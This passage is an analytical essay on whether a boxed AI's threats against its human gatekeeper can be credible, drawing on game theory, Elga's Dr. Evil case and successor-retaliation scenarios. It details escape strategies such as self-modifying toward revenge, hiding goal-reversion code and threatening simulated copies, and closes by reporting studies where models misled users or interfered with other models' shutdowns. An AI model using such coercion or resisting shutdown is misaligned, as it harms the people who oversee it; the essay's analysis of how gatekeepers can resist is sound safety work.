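Schelling also describes negotiators who stake their reputations. A union that deals with many employers can tell each one that a concession would ruin its position with the others. This works only if the other employers can learn both what the union demanded and what it accepted. If a laboratory kept its gatekeepers' conversations secret, the AI would have no such audience. Even with an audience, there is an argument that reputation should never work when the number of encounters is finite.

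### The chain-store paradox

A firm has branches in many towns and faces one possible competitor in each. When a competitor opens, the firm can either share the market or start a price war that hurts both. In 1978, the economist Reinhard Selten used backward induction to show that a rational firm would never fight the first few competitors to frighten off the rest. In the last town there is nobody left to frighten, so the firm shares the market. The competitor in the second-to-last town knows that a price war there would not change what happens in the last, so she expects the firm to share and enters too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town.

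The punishment game has the same structure. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) analyses a version with the following payoffs.

| | Competitor | Firm |
|---|---|---|
| She stays out | 0 | *a* |
| She enters and the firm shares | *b* | 0 |
| She enters and the firm fights | *b* − 1 | −1 |

Yielding to the AI corresponds to staying out of the market. Adding 10 to the gatekeeper's payoffs and dividing by 100 turns −10, 0 and −100 into 0, 0.1 and −0.9. This leaves her preferences unchanged and makes *b* equal to 0.1. The value of *a* is 10.

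Suppose an AI threatens one person after another, each of whom could give it something worth 10. By Selten's argument, the AI has no reason to punish the first person who refuses, even if it will threaten a thousand more.

Kreps and Wilson restore the effect of reputation by making the victims slightly unsure what the AI wants. Let *p* be the probability that it enjoys punishing people who refuse. An AI that enjoys punishing them always does so, and an ordinary AI may do the same to be mistaken for one. An ordinary AI gains nothing by punishing the last victim, so that victim yields only if *p* is more than 10%, as before.

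Suppose that two victims are left and *p* is 5%. If an ordinary AI never punished the first refusal, a punishment would convince the last victim that she faced a vengeful AI, and she would yield. The ordinary AI would then lose 1 by punishing but gain 10 when she yielded, so it would punish after all. If it always punished, however, the last victim would still think the chance of a vengeful AI was 5% after seeing a punishment. She would refuse, and the ordinary AI would have lost 1 and gained nothing.

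In equilibrium, the ordinary AI punishes the first refusal 47.4% of the time. Seeing a punishment then raises the last victim's estimate from 5% to exactly 10%. She is now indifferent, and yields one time in ten, which on average repays the AI's cost of 1. The first victim's total risk of punishment if she refuses is

5% + 95% × 47.4% ≈ 50%

This is far above 10%, so she yields, although she is 95% sure the AI takes no pleasure in punishment. With more victims to come, an even smaller suspicion is enough to make her yield.

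| Victims left, counting this one | Break-even chance that the AI is vengeful |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 1% |
| 3 | 0.1% |
| 6 | 1 in a million |

A companion paper, *Predation and Reputation* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982), also found that punishing early challengers can be rational when later ones are unsure of the firm's motives.

An AI that dealt with thousands of people and could hurt them one at a time might make its threats credible through reputation, without any commitment. The confined AI can't do this, because the first gatekeeper who yields sets it free, and it then has no need to frighten the others. It also can't make an example of the first one who refuses, because it can't reach her until it is out. At best, it could build a reputation if it ran in many boxes at once and one instance escaped and took revenge while the others were still confined.

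The laboratory would then have a reputation to protect as well. In Kreps and Wilson's second model, the firm faces a single competitor that can enter its market repeatedly, and neither is sure how tough the other is. Both may fight on at a loss, each hoping that the other will give up first. An AI with many gatekeepers to frighten could therefore end up in a long and damaging contest with the laboratory.

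### A taste for revenge

An AI that truly wanted revenge would not need a reputation for it. In Schelling's example, a man at the door says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10, and he is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. People can't easily choose to become vengeful, but an AI might be able to rewrite what it wants.

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) examines when an AGI, or artificial general intelligence, would change its own goals. An AGI normally has a strong reason to protect them. If it only wants paperclips, it will reject a change that would make it want drawing pins instead, because fewer paperclips would result. But a change of goals might make others treat it better. The paper discusses a suggestion by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro that an AI could add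 a desire for revenge to its utility function and then reveal it to its opponents.

In the punishment game, a small change to the AI's preferences is enough to make its threat credible. Suppose the AI rewrites itself so that leaving a refusal unpunished feels like a loss of 2. Once the gatekeeper has refused, the AI gets −1 by punishing her and −2 by sparing her, so it punishes her. If she can foresee this, she releases the AI, because she gets −10 by releasing it and −100 by refusing. The AI gains its freedom, which was worth 10 to it before the change, without having to punish her.

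Miller and colleagues list three conditions that are likely to hold in most cases where an AI changes its own goals: the AI expects the change to serve its old goals, it cares how others will treat it, and others can see its new goals at least in part. A confined AI easily meets the second condition. The third is much harder to meet, since nobody can yet read an advanced network's goals from its code. The AI may also be unable to change its goals, because developers can run a model without letting it alter its own weights, and can restore an earlier version if it does.

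Even a gatekeeper who saw the AI change its goals could not be sure that the change would last. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI might rewrite its goals and also hide a program that later changes them back. A threatening AI has a reason to do this, because the threat could still free it, and it would not have to carry out a pointless revenge if the threat failed.

An AI that can rewrite itself also has less reason to protect its reputation, because after breaking its word it could regain people's trust by visibly changing its goals. And if an AI could easily prove that it had bound itself, not doing so would be evidence that it hadn't. Miller and colleagues compare this to a well-known spell that forces people to tell the truth, which makes anyone who declines to cast it look dishonest. The confined AI could reply that it would prove its commitment if the gatekeeper were clever enough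 to follow the proof, which might be true but gives her no further evidence of the commitment.

### Whether carrying out a failed threat can be rational

An AI might not need to rewrite itself if carrying out a failed threat is already rational. The philosophers Gregory Kavka and David Gauthier disagreed about this during the Cold War, in the case of nuclear retaliation. A government might prevent an attack by sincerely intending to retaliate, but if the attack came anyway, retaliating would kill millions of people and save nobody.

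In "Some Paradoxes of Deterrence" (1978), Kavka argued that it can be right to form such an intention even though it would be wrong to act on it. But a rational and good person who understands this may be unable to form the intention. He made the point about rationality more simply in 1983 with his toxin puzzle. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that would make you ill for a day. You will have the money before the time comes to drink, and you may then change your mind. But you know that tomorrow you will have no reason to drink, and Kavka thought that this makes it impossible for a rational person to intend to do so. Similarly, a rational AI can't sincerely intend to punish the gatekeeper if it knows that it will have no reason to carry out the punishment.

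Gauthier replied in "Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality" (1984) that we should assess the intention and the act together. If forming the intention had the highest expected utility, then acting on it is rational too, even after the threat has failed. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 90% chance that the gatekeeper will yield to a sincere threat. Making one has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 1 = 8.9, compared with 0 for making no threat. On Gauthier's view, the AI should therefore make the threat and carry it out in the 10% of cases where the gatekeeper refuses. Kavka answers that an AI in one of those cases is choosing between −1 and 0, and that its earlier odds no longer matter.

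Gauthier later changed his mind about many threats. In "Assure and Threaten" (1994), he proposed that an agent should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves it better off than if it had never adopted the plan. In the previous section's example, an AI should therefore keep its promise after its release, because it ends up with 999, compared with 0 if it had made no promise and stayed confined. It should not carry out a failed threat, because it would end up with −1, compared with 0 if it had never made the threat. If an AI reasoned this way, its promises of reward would be more credible than its threats of punishment. Gauthier allowed an exception for threats that belong to a general policy that benefits the agent overall, but a confined AI with one gatekeeper may have no further use for such a policy.

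It matters less to the gatekeeper whether Gauthier or Kavka is right than which of them the AI agrees with. An AI that reasons as Gauthier did in 1984 would punish her even if nothing forced it to. She cannot check how the AI reasons, and one that agrees with Kavka has a strong incentive to claim that it agrees with Gauthier, because that would make its threat more credible.

### Deliberate ignorance

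The devices for binding an AI to its threat all depend on the gatekeeper finding out about them. In the 2010 web debate about AIs that torture, one participant asked why anybody would bother to verify an opponent's commitment when she would be better off if the opponent couldn't commit. A hitchhiker and a driver both benefit if the driver can read the hitchhiker's face, but only the AI benefits if the gatekeeper can confirm its threat.

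Yet reading the AI's code can seem sensible. Suppose she thinks there is a 5% chance that the AI has bound itself to punish her, and that she could find out for certain by reading the code.

- If she refuses without looking: 0.05 × (−100) = −5
- If she looks, and yields only if it has bound itself: 0.05 × (−10) + 0.95 × 0 = −0.5

If the AI has already made its choice, she does ten times better by looking. But its choice may depend on what it expects her to do. If it knows that she will look and then yield, it gains 10 by binding itself, so it does, and she ends up with −10. She ends up with 0 if it knows that she will refuse without looking, because it could then only lose 1 by binding itself and has no reason to do so. The problem resembles Newcomb's, because reading the code helps her once it is written, but being the kind of person who reads it gives the AI a reason to write it. The AI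 doesn't need to be sure what she will do. By the same calculation as for *y*, a commitment is worthwhile if the chance that she will look and yield is more than 1 in 11.

Schelling noticed the same advantage in ignorance. When two people bargain by letter, the one known to be unable to receive messages is often better off, because nothing the other writes can deter him. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* concludes that AIs may find it easier to commit to cooperation than to extortion. People who want to trade will help verify each other's promises, whereas the target of a threat doesn't want to learn more about it. The exception is a device so simple that the target can't avoid understanding it, such as a bomb with a visible timer.

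In the 2010 debate, someone answered that the AI could also bind itself to punish anyone who refuses to inspect its code, so the gatekeeper would have to look to be safe. The first participant asked how the gatekeeper would know about this second commitment. If she could learn of it only by inspecting the code, she could decline to inspect it for the same reason as before. The AI might then claim a third commitment, to punish people who don't check the second, but she would have no more evidence for that one. However many commitments the AI adds, it must at some point rely on her believing something she hasn't checked.

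Her prior beliefs could end the regress. If she thinks, before reading anything, that an AI like this has more than a 10% chance of torturing people who neither look nor yield, ignorance won't protect her, and refusing without looking is worse for her than releasing it. She might believe this because of how its developers trained it or because earlier versions did something similar. She shouldn't believe it merely because the AI says so, since an AI that has made no such commitment would say the same thing and loses nothing by saying it.

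The gatekeeper cannot read the AI's code, so she could not trust its promise, but the same inability helps her against its threat. The AI gains little by binding itself to carry out the threat, because she could not tell a genuine commitment from a fake. She is still in danger if the AI wrongly expects her to look at its code, understand the commitment and give in. It may then bind itself anyway and have to carry out a threat she never believed.

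## Threats against copies of the gatekeeper

The threats in the last section work only if the AI escapes its box or finds someone to act for it. In a scene Stuart Armstrong wrote in 2010, the AI makes a threat it could carry out while still confined. It tells a gatekeeper called Dave that unless he lets it out, it will create several million conscious copies of him inside itself and torture each one for what the copy would experience as a thousand years. In case Dave doesn't care about copies, the AI adds that it will put them all in exactly the situation he was in five minutes ago, replay his experiences since then, and torture only those who refuse to release it. Then it asks how certain he is that he is outside the box.

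A copy would remember sitting down at the terminal and would read the same words on the same screen. One participant in the web debate that followed argued that he couldn't be a copy, because the AI was still waiting for his answer and so hadn't made any copies yet. But every copy would reason the same way and be wrong. If the AI makes a million copies and the gatekeeper thinks she is equally likely to be any of the 1,000,001 people in her position, her credence that she is the original is about one in a million.

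### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

The philosopher Adam Elga had already defended equal credence with a similar story in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004). Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from a base on the moon when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which he knows never misleads anyone. The Force has created a duplicate of him, who is reading the same message in a replica of his base. It will torture the duplicate unless he surrenders within ten minutes.

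- (E1) Dr. Evil knows that he and the duplicate are in the same subjective state.
- (E2) If someone knows that several people in his world share his subjective state, he should give equal credence to being each of them.
- (E3) So he should be 50% confident that he is the duplicate.
- (E4) His plans are not worth a 50% risk of torture.
- So he should surrender.

Dr. Evil can't use his memory of growing up as Dr. Evil to work out whether he is the original or the duplicate, because the duplicate has the same memory. Elga's Indifference principle (E2) applies only to people within one possible world. Elga thinks it would be absurd to give equal credence to being an ordinary person and to being a brain in a vat in some other possible world. E2 therefore can't be used to estimate how likely it is that a confined AI has made any copies.

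Elga tries to derive E2 from simpler assumptions. Researchers duplicate a man called Al in his sleep and toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads. In one version both men wake. In another, only Al wakes if the coin lands heads, and only the duplicate wakes if it lands tails. Elga claims that whoever wakes in the second version should still give heads 10%, since he has learned nothing about the coin. Write HA for "heads, and I am Al", TD for "tails, and I am the duplicate", and so on. The coin has nothing to do with who Al is, so in the first version:

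- If he learned that he was Al: P(HA) / (P(HA) + P(TA)) = 10%
- If he learned that HA or TD was true, as in the second version: P(HA) / (P(HA) + P(TD)) = 10%

It follows that P(TA) = P(TD), so if the coin landed tails, he is as likely to be Al as the duplicate. The same then holds for heads.

In *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021) object that the second line assumes what Elga wants to prove. If Al starts out 90% confident that he is Al, then P(HA) = 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and P(TD) = 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so when he wakes in the second version he should raise his credence in heads from 10% to 50%, and no contradiction follows. Elga replied by email that the 10% claim could be a premise in its own right. They think this would convince only someone who already accepts E2, but they consider E2 reasonable when there is no evidence either way, and they agree that Dr.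 Evil should surrender.

Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, rejects E2 itself. He distinguishes risk from uncertainty. Roulette involves risk because a player has good reason to give each number a particular probability, while nobody has good reason to give a particular probability to a nuclear attack this century. He argues that not knowing who you are is a case of uncertainty, and that ignorance shouldn't produce a number as precise as 50%. Dr. Evil could treat both possibilities alike by giving each the same range, such as 20% to 80%.

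He answers the argument about Al's coin with an example about a horse race. Mack rolls a fair die to decide which of six horses to back. Jane, who knows nothing about horses, gives a roll of 2 a probability of one sixth. Then she hears that Mack's horse has won. A roll of 2 now means that horse 2 won the race, so she no longer has a precise probability for it. Likewise, once heads means "I am Al", Al's credence in heads should become as vague as his credence about who he is.

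Weatherson also shows that E2 causes problems when there are infinitely many duplicates. If each has a serial number, E2 gives every number a probability of zero, even though each duplicate is certain to have one. No finite computer could make infinitely many copies, but he argues that the mere possibility of infinitely many causes similar problems.

Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, goes further and denies that reason requires any particular credence here. When you wake without an alarm and wonder what time it is, a physical process has determined when you woke, and your credences should reflect it. No such process places a person in Dr. Evil or in his duplicate. Both exist, and there is no further fact to assign a probability to. Adlam argues that such credences only express a person's goals. On that view, the question Armstrong's AI asks the gatekeeper has no correct answer, and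 she has to decide whose interests to serve. Acting as if she were a copy serves most of the people in her position, while acting as if she were the original serves the woman outside.

*Algorithmic idealism* (2024) offers another reason to ignore the number of copies. It denies that "I am in a simulation" states a fact, and argues that people should base their expectations on what an ideal method of induction would predict from their present state. On this view, an AI would gain nothing by claiming to have a billion copies of the gatekeeper instead of a million.

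### Three gatekeepers

Suppose that E2 is right, that a million copies are already running, and that the AI will do as it says. The original gatekeeper and the copies all reason alike and give the same answer, but only the original's answer opens the box. As before, a year of torture is assumed to be 100 times as bad as an ordinary year is good, so a thousand years of torture is as bad as losing 100,000 ordinary years. Releasing the AI kills everyone outside, so the original loses 40 years of life and the other 8 billion people lose 320 billion years in total. The table gives the expected loss, in years, for three gatekeepers with different concerns.

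| What she cares about | Causal: release | Causal: refuse | Evidential: release | Evidential: refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only what happens to her | 0.00004 | 100,000 | 0.00004 | 100,000 |
| Herself and her copies equally | 0.00004 | 100,000 | 40 | 100 billion |
| Only the people outside | 320,000 | 0 | 320 billion | 0 |

Under causal decision theory, her answer affects the world only if she is the original, so she divides the 320 billion years by about a million. Under evidential decision theory, she can infer from her answer what all the others will say, including the original. The two theories still agree in every row. The first two gatekeepers should release the AI and the third should refuse. The number of copies doesn't change this, because a gatekeeper has nothing to lose if she is a copy.

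The first gatekeeper should release the AI even if she thinks she is probably not a copy. If *c* is her credence that she is a copy, she should release it when 100,000*c* > 40(1 − *c*), or when *c* is above about 1 in 2,500. Weatherson's range of credences therefore helps her justify refusing only if it extends below that threshold. Every credence in a range of 20% to 80% favors release.

A gatekeeper who cares equally about everyone adds the second and third rows. She should refuse under both theories, because the deaths outside are 3.2 times as bad as the torture of a million copies. If the AI threatens more than 3.2 million copies, she should release it, and Armstrong's AI threatens "several million". But an AI willing to torture millions of people to get out might torture far more once free.

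Suppose a gatekeeper counts her own torture in full, a year of a stranger's life as *w* years of her own, and the other copies' torture not at all. Under causal theory, she should refuse if *w* × 320,000 > 100,000, so she must value a stranger's year at nearly four months of her own life. Under evidential theory, she should refuse if *w* × 320 billion > 100,000, so she need only value it at about ten seconds. Causal theory makes her much easier to threaten because she can reason that someone else will almost certainly be the one who ends the world.

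Functional theory tells a gatekeeper to decide as if she were choosing for the original and all the copies at once. If the AI makes copies only when it predicts that the threat will work, it never copies a gatekeeper who is disposed to refuse, so all three gatekeepers should refuse. If it makes copies regardless of what it predicts, the second and third gatekeepers should do the same as under evidential theory.

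For the first gatekeeper, the answer then depends on what she means by "herself". Before she sat down, she knew she was the original, and she wanted the person at the terminal to refuse and let the copies suffer. After reading the threat, she thinks she is almost certainly a copy and wants to say yes. Functional theory doesn't by itself determine which view of her own interest she should act on. The copies are as closely connected psychologically to the woman who sat down as the original is, so if Parfit was right that this connection is what matters in survival, she had reason to fear for them from the start.

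A causal theorist might also wonder why the AI is running copies. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, study the suggestion that someone facing Newcomb's predictor should suspect she is a simulation run to make the prediction. If she gives that a 50% chance, taking one box is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500 more than taking both, so causal theory recommends taking one box after all.

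The AI might try its threat on a simulated gatekeeper before making it to the real one. A gatekeeper who cares about the world would then have a causal reason to refuse even if she were the simulation, since her refusal could persuade the AI not to threaten the real gatekeeper. This argument assumes that the simulated gatekeeper wants the real one to do well. If she is selfish, it gives her no reason to accept torture.

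### Copies that suffer whatever they answer

In another version from the web debate, the AI will create the copies only if the original gatekeeper refuses to release it, and will torture them whatever they say. If the gatekeeper is a copy, nothing she does can help her, so she might as well answer as if she were the original.

Under evidential theory, however, a selfish gatekeeper should release the AI and lose 40 years rather than expect a thousand years of torture. If she refuses, the original must have refused too, since she is either the original or a copy made because the original refused. A million copies then exist, and she is almost certainly one of them. If exact copies always answer as the original did, saying yes would show that there are no copies and that she is outside. Under causal theory she should refuse, since she is safe from the torture if she is outside, and her answer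 makes no difference if she is a copy. This has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with a long life or torture in place of the money.

The person who proposed this version thought that the copies need not resemble the gatekeeper, so the AI would not have to scan her brain. But then her answer is much weaker evidence about whether she is the original. If the million simulated people decide for themselves and 1% say yes, 10,000 of them give the same answer as an original who releases the AI. A gatekeeper who goes by the number of people in each position would therefore get little reassurance from saying yes.

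People outside could make copies too. Elga admits he is uncomfortable with his conclusion, because Dr. Evil could have protected himself by installing hundreds of brains in vats, each in the same state as his own and facing torture if it surrendered. The Philosophy Defense Force could reply with thousands, and Dr. Evil with millions.

The gatekeeper's laboratory could offer a kinder incentive by promising that a safe AI will one day run copies of her through this same conversation and give a thousand happy years to each one that refuses to release the confined AI. To offset the threat on the scale used here, the laboratory would need more than 100 copies for every one of the confined AI's. The gatekeeper could not check whether either side had made any copies.

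### Computing power and data

The thousand-year duration is the least believable part of the threat. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. If the AI's hardware were equally efficient, a million copies running at normal speed would need 20 megawatts, which a large computing centre could supply. But at that speed the torture would take a thousand years, and the gatekeeper can switch the machine off in a minute. To finish in that minute, the AI would have to run the copies about 500 million times faster. That would take 10¹⁶ watts, roughly 500 times as much power as humanity uses.

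If the AI ran a million copies at normal speed and the gatekeeper switched it off after a minute, they would suffer for a total of 1.9 years. That counts as 190 ordinary years on the scale above, compared with the 100 billion the AI threatened. Switching it off would also end the copies' lives, though they had no future except what the AI chose to give them. The AI could claim to have tortured them before it spoke, but then it must have predicted the whole conversation. It could instead threaten to make the copies after escaping some other way, but she could then weigh its chance of escape, as with any other threat of later punishment.

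An exact copy also requires far more information about the gatekeeper than the AI could get from talking to her. Two hours of fast typing comes to about 30,000 characters, which carry perhaps 30,000 bits of information, while a brain has roughly 10¹⁴ connections between its cells. Even at one bit per connection, the conversation would supply less than a billionth of the information needed. The AI could infer much of the rest from what it knows about people in general, but not her private memories. This objection would be much weaker if the laboratory had let the AI study a detailed scan of her brain.

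The AI might not need an exact copy. A simulated person with an invented childhood would believe it was real, and the gatekeeper can't compare her memories with the original's. But E2 covers only people in the same subjective state. If the copies have different memories from the original, "I am a copy" means that the life she remembers never happened to anyone, which is much more like the suspicion that one is a brain in a vat. Elga thinks it reasonable to give such hypotheses very little credence, even though no evidence rules them out. Some worry remains, because someone who knew that a million invented gatekeepers existed alongside a single real one would have good reason to wonder about her own past.

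### Consciousness and evidence

If simulated people can't be conscious, the AI can't torture copies of the gatekeeper, and she can be sure she isn't a copy because she is conscious. Some philosophers think that any system that processes information as a brain does would have the same experiences. Others think that consciousness depends on living tissue or some other physical feature that a simulation lacks. No experiment has settled the matter. Copies without experiences could still matter under functional decision theory, because the AI could use them to learn how the gatekeeper decides.

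Even an AI with the power, the data and the ability to make conscious copies of the gatekeeper may not make any. She can't see inside the box, so a lie would frighten her as much as the truth. The AI also gains nothing by torturing a copy that has already refused to release it, because the original never finds out. The threat is most worrying if she knows that the AI's design makes it trustworthy, a case Armstrong asks his readers to consider.

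The gatekeeper is unlikely to get good evidence that copies of her exist. The AI could easily convince a copy by making the moon vanish from her sky, but the copy would then know that she couldn't release the AI, and she would no longer be in the same state as the original. If the AI wants the original to stay unsure, it can't give anyone proof, so she learns very little from seeing an ordinary sky. The AI could show the original that it can model her by predicting what she will type next, but a good prediction doesn't require a conscious copy.

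Suppose the gatekeeper puts the chance that a million conscious copies of her exist at 1 in 20,000. There is a separate dispute about how confident she should then be that she is one of them. Cooper and colleagues illustrate it with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor makes its prediction at random, and if it lands tails, it simulates the agent. "Halfers" keep the chance of tails at one half, because the agent would face the choice either way, so they give her a 1 in 4 chance of being the simulation. "Thirders" count the people she might be, one on heads and two on tails, so they give her a 1 in 3 chance.

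For the gatekeeper the gap is much wider. If *h* is the probability that the AI has made *N* copies, her credence that she is one of them is:

- Halfing: *h* × *N* / (*N* + 1)
- Thirding: *hN* / (*hN* + 1)

| Chance that a million copies exist | Halfing | Thirding |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 99.9998% |
| 1% | 1% | 99.99% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.005% | 98% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0001% | 50% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0000001% | 0.1% |

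At a credence of 1 in 20,000, a selfish halfer should refuse to release the AI, because the break-even credence was about 1 in 2,500. A selfish thirder should release it even at one in a billion. The thirder's reasoning is open to Pascal's mugging, because the AI can raise *N* by typing a larger number.

At 1 in 20,000, a thirder thinks there is a 98% chance that she is a copy. But there is a 2% chance that she is the real gatekeeper, in which case releasing the AI would put 320 billion years of other people's lives at risk. Under causal theory, she should still refuse if she values a year of a stranger's life at more than about eight minutes of her own.

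## Retaliation by a later AI for one that was shut down

An AI that the gatekeeper has switched off cannot torture anyone. But it can tell her beforehand that another AI will do it. A copy that someone restores from a backup, or a successor that wants what it wanted, will one day be free and will punish whoever shut it down. For premise T2 to hold in this form, five things must be true:

- (R1) A copy or successor comes to exist and gains enough power to do as it likes.
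- (R2) It knows what the gatekeeper did.
- (R3) It can reach her, or recreate her from records.
- (R4) It has a reason to spend resources on punishing an act that it cannot undo.
- (R5) When she made her decision, she could foresee that it would.

Whether the later AI punishes her depends on R1 to R4. R5 matters because an AI that punishes people only to influence them has no motive to punish someone who could not have foreseen the punishment.

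### How the probabilities multiply

The estimates below are invented, and each assumes that the conditions above it hold.

| Condition | Sceptical | Middling | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1: a successor takes power | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| R2: it knows what she did | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| R3: it can reach or recreate her | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| R4: it has a reason to punish her | 0.1% | 5% | 50% |
| Chance that it punishes her | 1 in a million | 1 in 500 | 21% |

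In the punishment game, the gatekeeper lost 10 if the AI got free and 100 if it also tortured her. If a successor takes power, she loses the same 10 as for releasing the AI herself. Her expected loss from refusing is therefore 0.1 on the sceptical estimates, 1.2 on the middling ones and 24 on the generous ones, compared with 10 for releasing the AI now. Most of the 1.2 comes from the risk of a takeover, which releasing the AI would make certain. Release is the better choice only on the generous estimates, and even then refusal becomes better if the chance that a successor has a reason to punish her is lowered below 13%.

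A person who counts every year of endless torture equally can't dismiss even a one-in-a-million chance that a later AI would torture her for shutting down the confined one. She has to compare it with the chance that the confined AI would torture her after its release.

Multiplying the conditions' average probabilities can understate the chance that they all hold, because they tend to hold or fail together. Suppose that a successor is equally likely to take power within twenty years or more than a century from now. Within twenty years, the gatekeeper may still be alive and the laboratory's logs intact, so let R2 and R3 each have a 90% chance. After a century, let each have a 10% chance. The chance that both hold is then 41% (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1). Each condition has an average chance of 50%, so multiplying the averages would give only 25%.

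Other links between the conditions reduce her risk. A laboratory whose AI has just threatened to torture someone has a strong reason not to build another like it, so the threat makes a successor less likely. A successor that controls everything could easily reach her, but it would no longer need to frighten anyone by hurting her.

If the gatekeeper has died by the time a later AI could retaliate, the AI would have to recreate her. Without a detailed scan of her brain, the result would probably be a new person with some of her habits and opinions. That person's suffering would be terrible, but self-interest gives the gatekeeper much less reason to fear it than to fear her own.

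### Why punish an act that is already past

Suppose a successor has taken power and nobody can threaten it any more. It reads the logs and learns that the gatekeeper refused to release the earlier AI. Punishing her would lower the successor's utility by 1, as before, and could not change her decision.

Under causal decision theory, a later AI should not punish the gatekeeper who refused to release its predecessor. Evidential decision theory gives the same result if the AI has read the logs and knows she refused, because punishing her would indicate only that it was about to waste resources. An AI that did not yet know how its predecessor ended might have a reason to adopt a rule of punishing those who refuse. If people foresee what later AIs will do, adopting the rule would suggest that the gatekeeper had foreseen it and given in. But the AI would have to adopt the rule before checking, and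 if it had to fight for power itself, it could already guess that nobody had released its predecessor.

Functional decision theory is the most likely of the three to recommend punishment, because it tells the successor to choose as if it were also settling what the gatekeeper predicted. Let *a* be the chance that she releases the first AI if a successor would punish refusal, and *b* the chance that she releases it if a successor would not. Freedom was worth 10 to the first AI, and the successor wants the same things. If a successor is certain to get the chance to punish her, the two policies are worth:

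- Punish refusal: 10*a* − (1 − *a*)
- Spare her: 10*b*

Punishing is better when *a* > (1 + 10*b*) / 11. If she would release the AI 1% of the time without the prospect of punishment, that prospect has to raise the rate above 10%.

However, *a* and *b* can differ only if she can tell which kind of successor is coming, and nobody has built it yet. Its predecessor has described it to her, but a predecessor that wanted to get out would give the same description either way. If she is only guessing, *a* equals *b*, and under functional theory the successor should spare her, for the same reason that a released AI should break a promise she could not check.

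A successor that is still struggling for power might publicly hurt one gatekeeper to frighten others who could still switch it off, as in the chain-store paradox. Causal decision theory can recommend this, because the punishment affects what others do next. But that motive lasts only until the successor has won, so it gives no reason to torture anyone for ever.

The reasoning above assumes that punishment uses up resources and has no value to the AI in itself. But an AI might want revenge for its own sake. Taking revenge would then be rational under all three theories if the AI wanted it more than anything else it could do with those resources.

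| | Revenge as a policy | Revenge for its own sake |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI gets from it | People who foresee it are more likely to yield | She suffers, which it wants |
| If she could not foresee it | No reason to punish her | It punishes her anyway |
| If she was plainly going to refuse | No reason to punish her | It punishes her anyway |

Being hard to influence doesn't protect the gatekeeper from a vengeful successor, so her risk depends on how likely such an AI is to exist. A successor might inherit a desire for revenge from its predecessor's code, or learn it from stories about vengeful machines. Yielding wouldn't reliably protect her either, because an AI that resents confinement might punish her for the hours she kept it confined before she gave in.

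### Whether a successor inherits the threat

The first AI may have sincerely committed itself to punishing her. Whether that commitment extends to a later AI depends on what the two have in common.

If an AI that was shut down and its restored backup share the same code, they will decide alike in the same circumstances. Functional decision theory treats their choices as a single decision, so the backup would punish the person who shut down the original if, and only if, the original would have done so in its place. Restoring the AI therefore restores its commitment to retaliate but doesn't strengthen it. If the original would have seen no point in revenge after a failed threat, the backup won't either.

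Shared memories matter less than a shared way of making decisions. A successor that had its predecessor's memories but made decisions differently would know about the threat and remember who refused, but that knowledge alone wouldn't make it want to retaliate.

An AI that shares nothing with its predecessor except its goals has the weakest connection to it. If both want paperclips, the successor would torture the gatekeeper only if that produced more paperclips, and it doesn't. Governments often repay debts that earlier governments ran up, but usually because they want to borrow again. An AI that has taken over the world doesn't need anyone to trust it, so it has no similar reason to carry out its predecessor's threats.

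It also matters whether the AI itself thinks of a successor as "me". Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained different versions of five open-weight models on statements that "I" refers to the model's weights, the process now running, the whole model family, its goal or its preferences. The training text expressed no wishes or values. Hao and Ho then gave the models hypothetical choices about shutdown, copying and successors.

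| What "I" refers to | Calls an identical deployment "me" | Accepts shutdown if an identical deployment takes over | Would train its successor as its own continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | Under 1% | 47% | 4% |
| Weights | 70% | 74% | 11% |
| Model family | 39% | 74% | 48% |
| Goal | 80% | 95% | 44% |
| Preferences | 83% | 84% | 43% |
| Running process | 0% | 11% | 10% |

The models that identified with something a successor could carry on were more willing to build a successor like themselves, which makes R1 somewhat more likely. They also objected less to shutdown when an identical deployment would take over. The models that identified with the running process objected most to shutdown, but they never described another deployment as themselves.

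That makes it hard to explain how an AI could avenge its own death. If an AI is its goal, it survives in a successor that pursues that goal, and the gatekeeper never killed it. If it was the process she switched off, it is dead and the successor is a different AI. This doesn't rule out revenge, since people avenge their relatives and injuries they survived. But the successor would need a motive other than its own death.

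These are answers to multiple-choice questions, and Hao and Ho trained each version only once. None of the options involved punishing anybody.

### Whether present models stand up for each other

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) gave eight leading models routine tasks that would lead to another model's shutdown. Nobody asked them to protect the other model, but all eight sometimes did, for example by misleading their users or interfering with the shutdown. They did so more often when the other model had been cooperative in the past, but they sometimes did so even when it hadn't.

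*Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the models, found the same general pattern, though some models' rates differed considerably from the original. The replication also tested four models with a human employee who would lose his job in place of the AI they had protected. They protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI, which is hard to explain by loyalty among AIs. More reasoning made the behaviour more common in one model and less common in two others, so it may not come from a single stable motive.

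Nobody knows what causes it. The original researchers suggest in a Fortune article (2026) that the models may be copying human behaviour from their training data. They also mention two other possible causes, a general reluctance to harm other agents and "something resembling AI solidarity". The result for human employees counts against solidarity and fits the other two explanations better.

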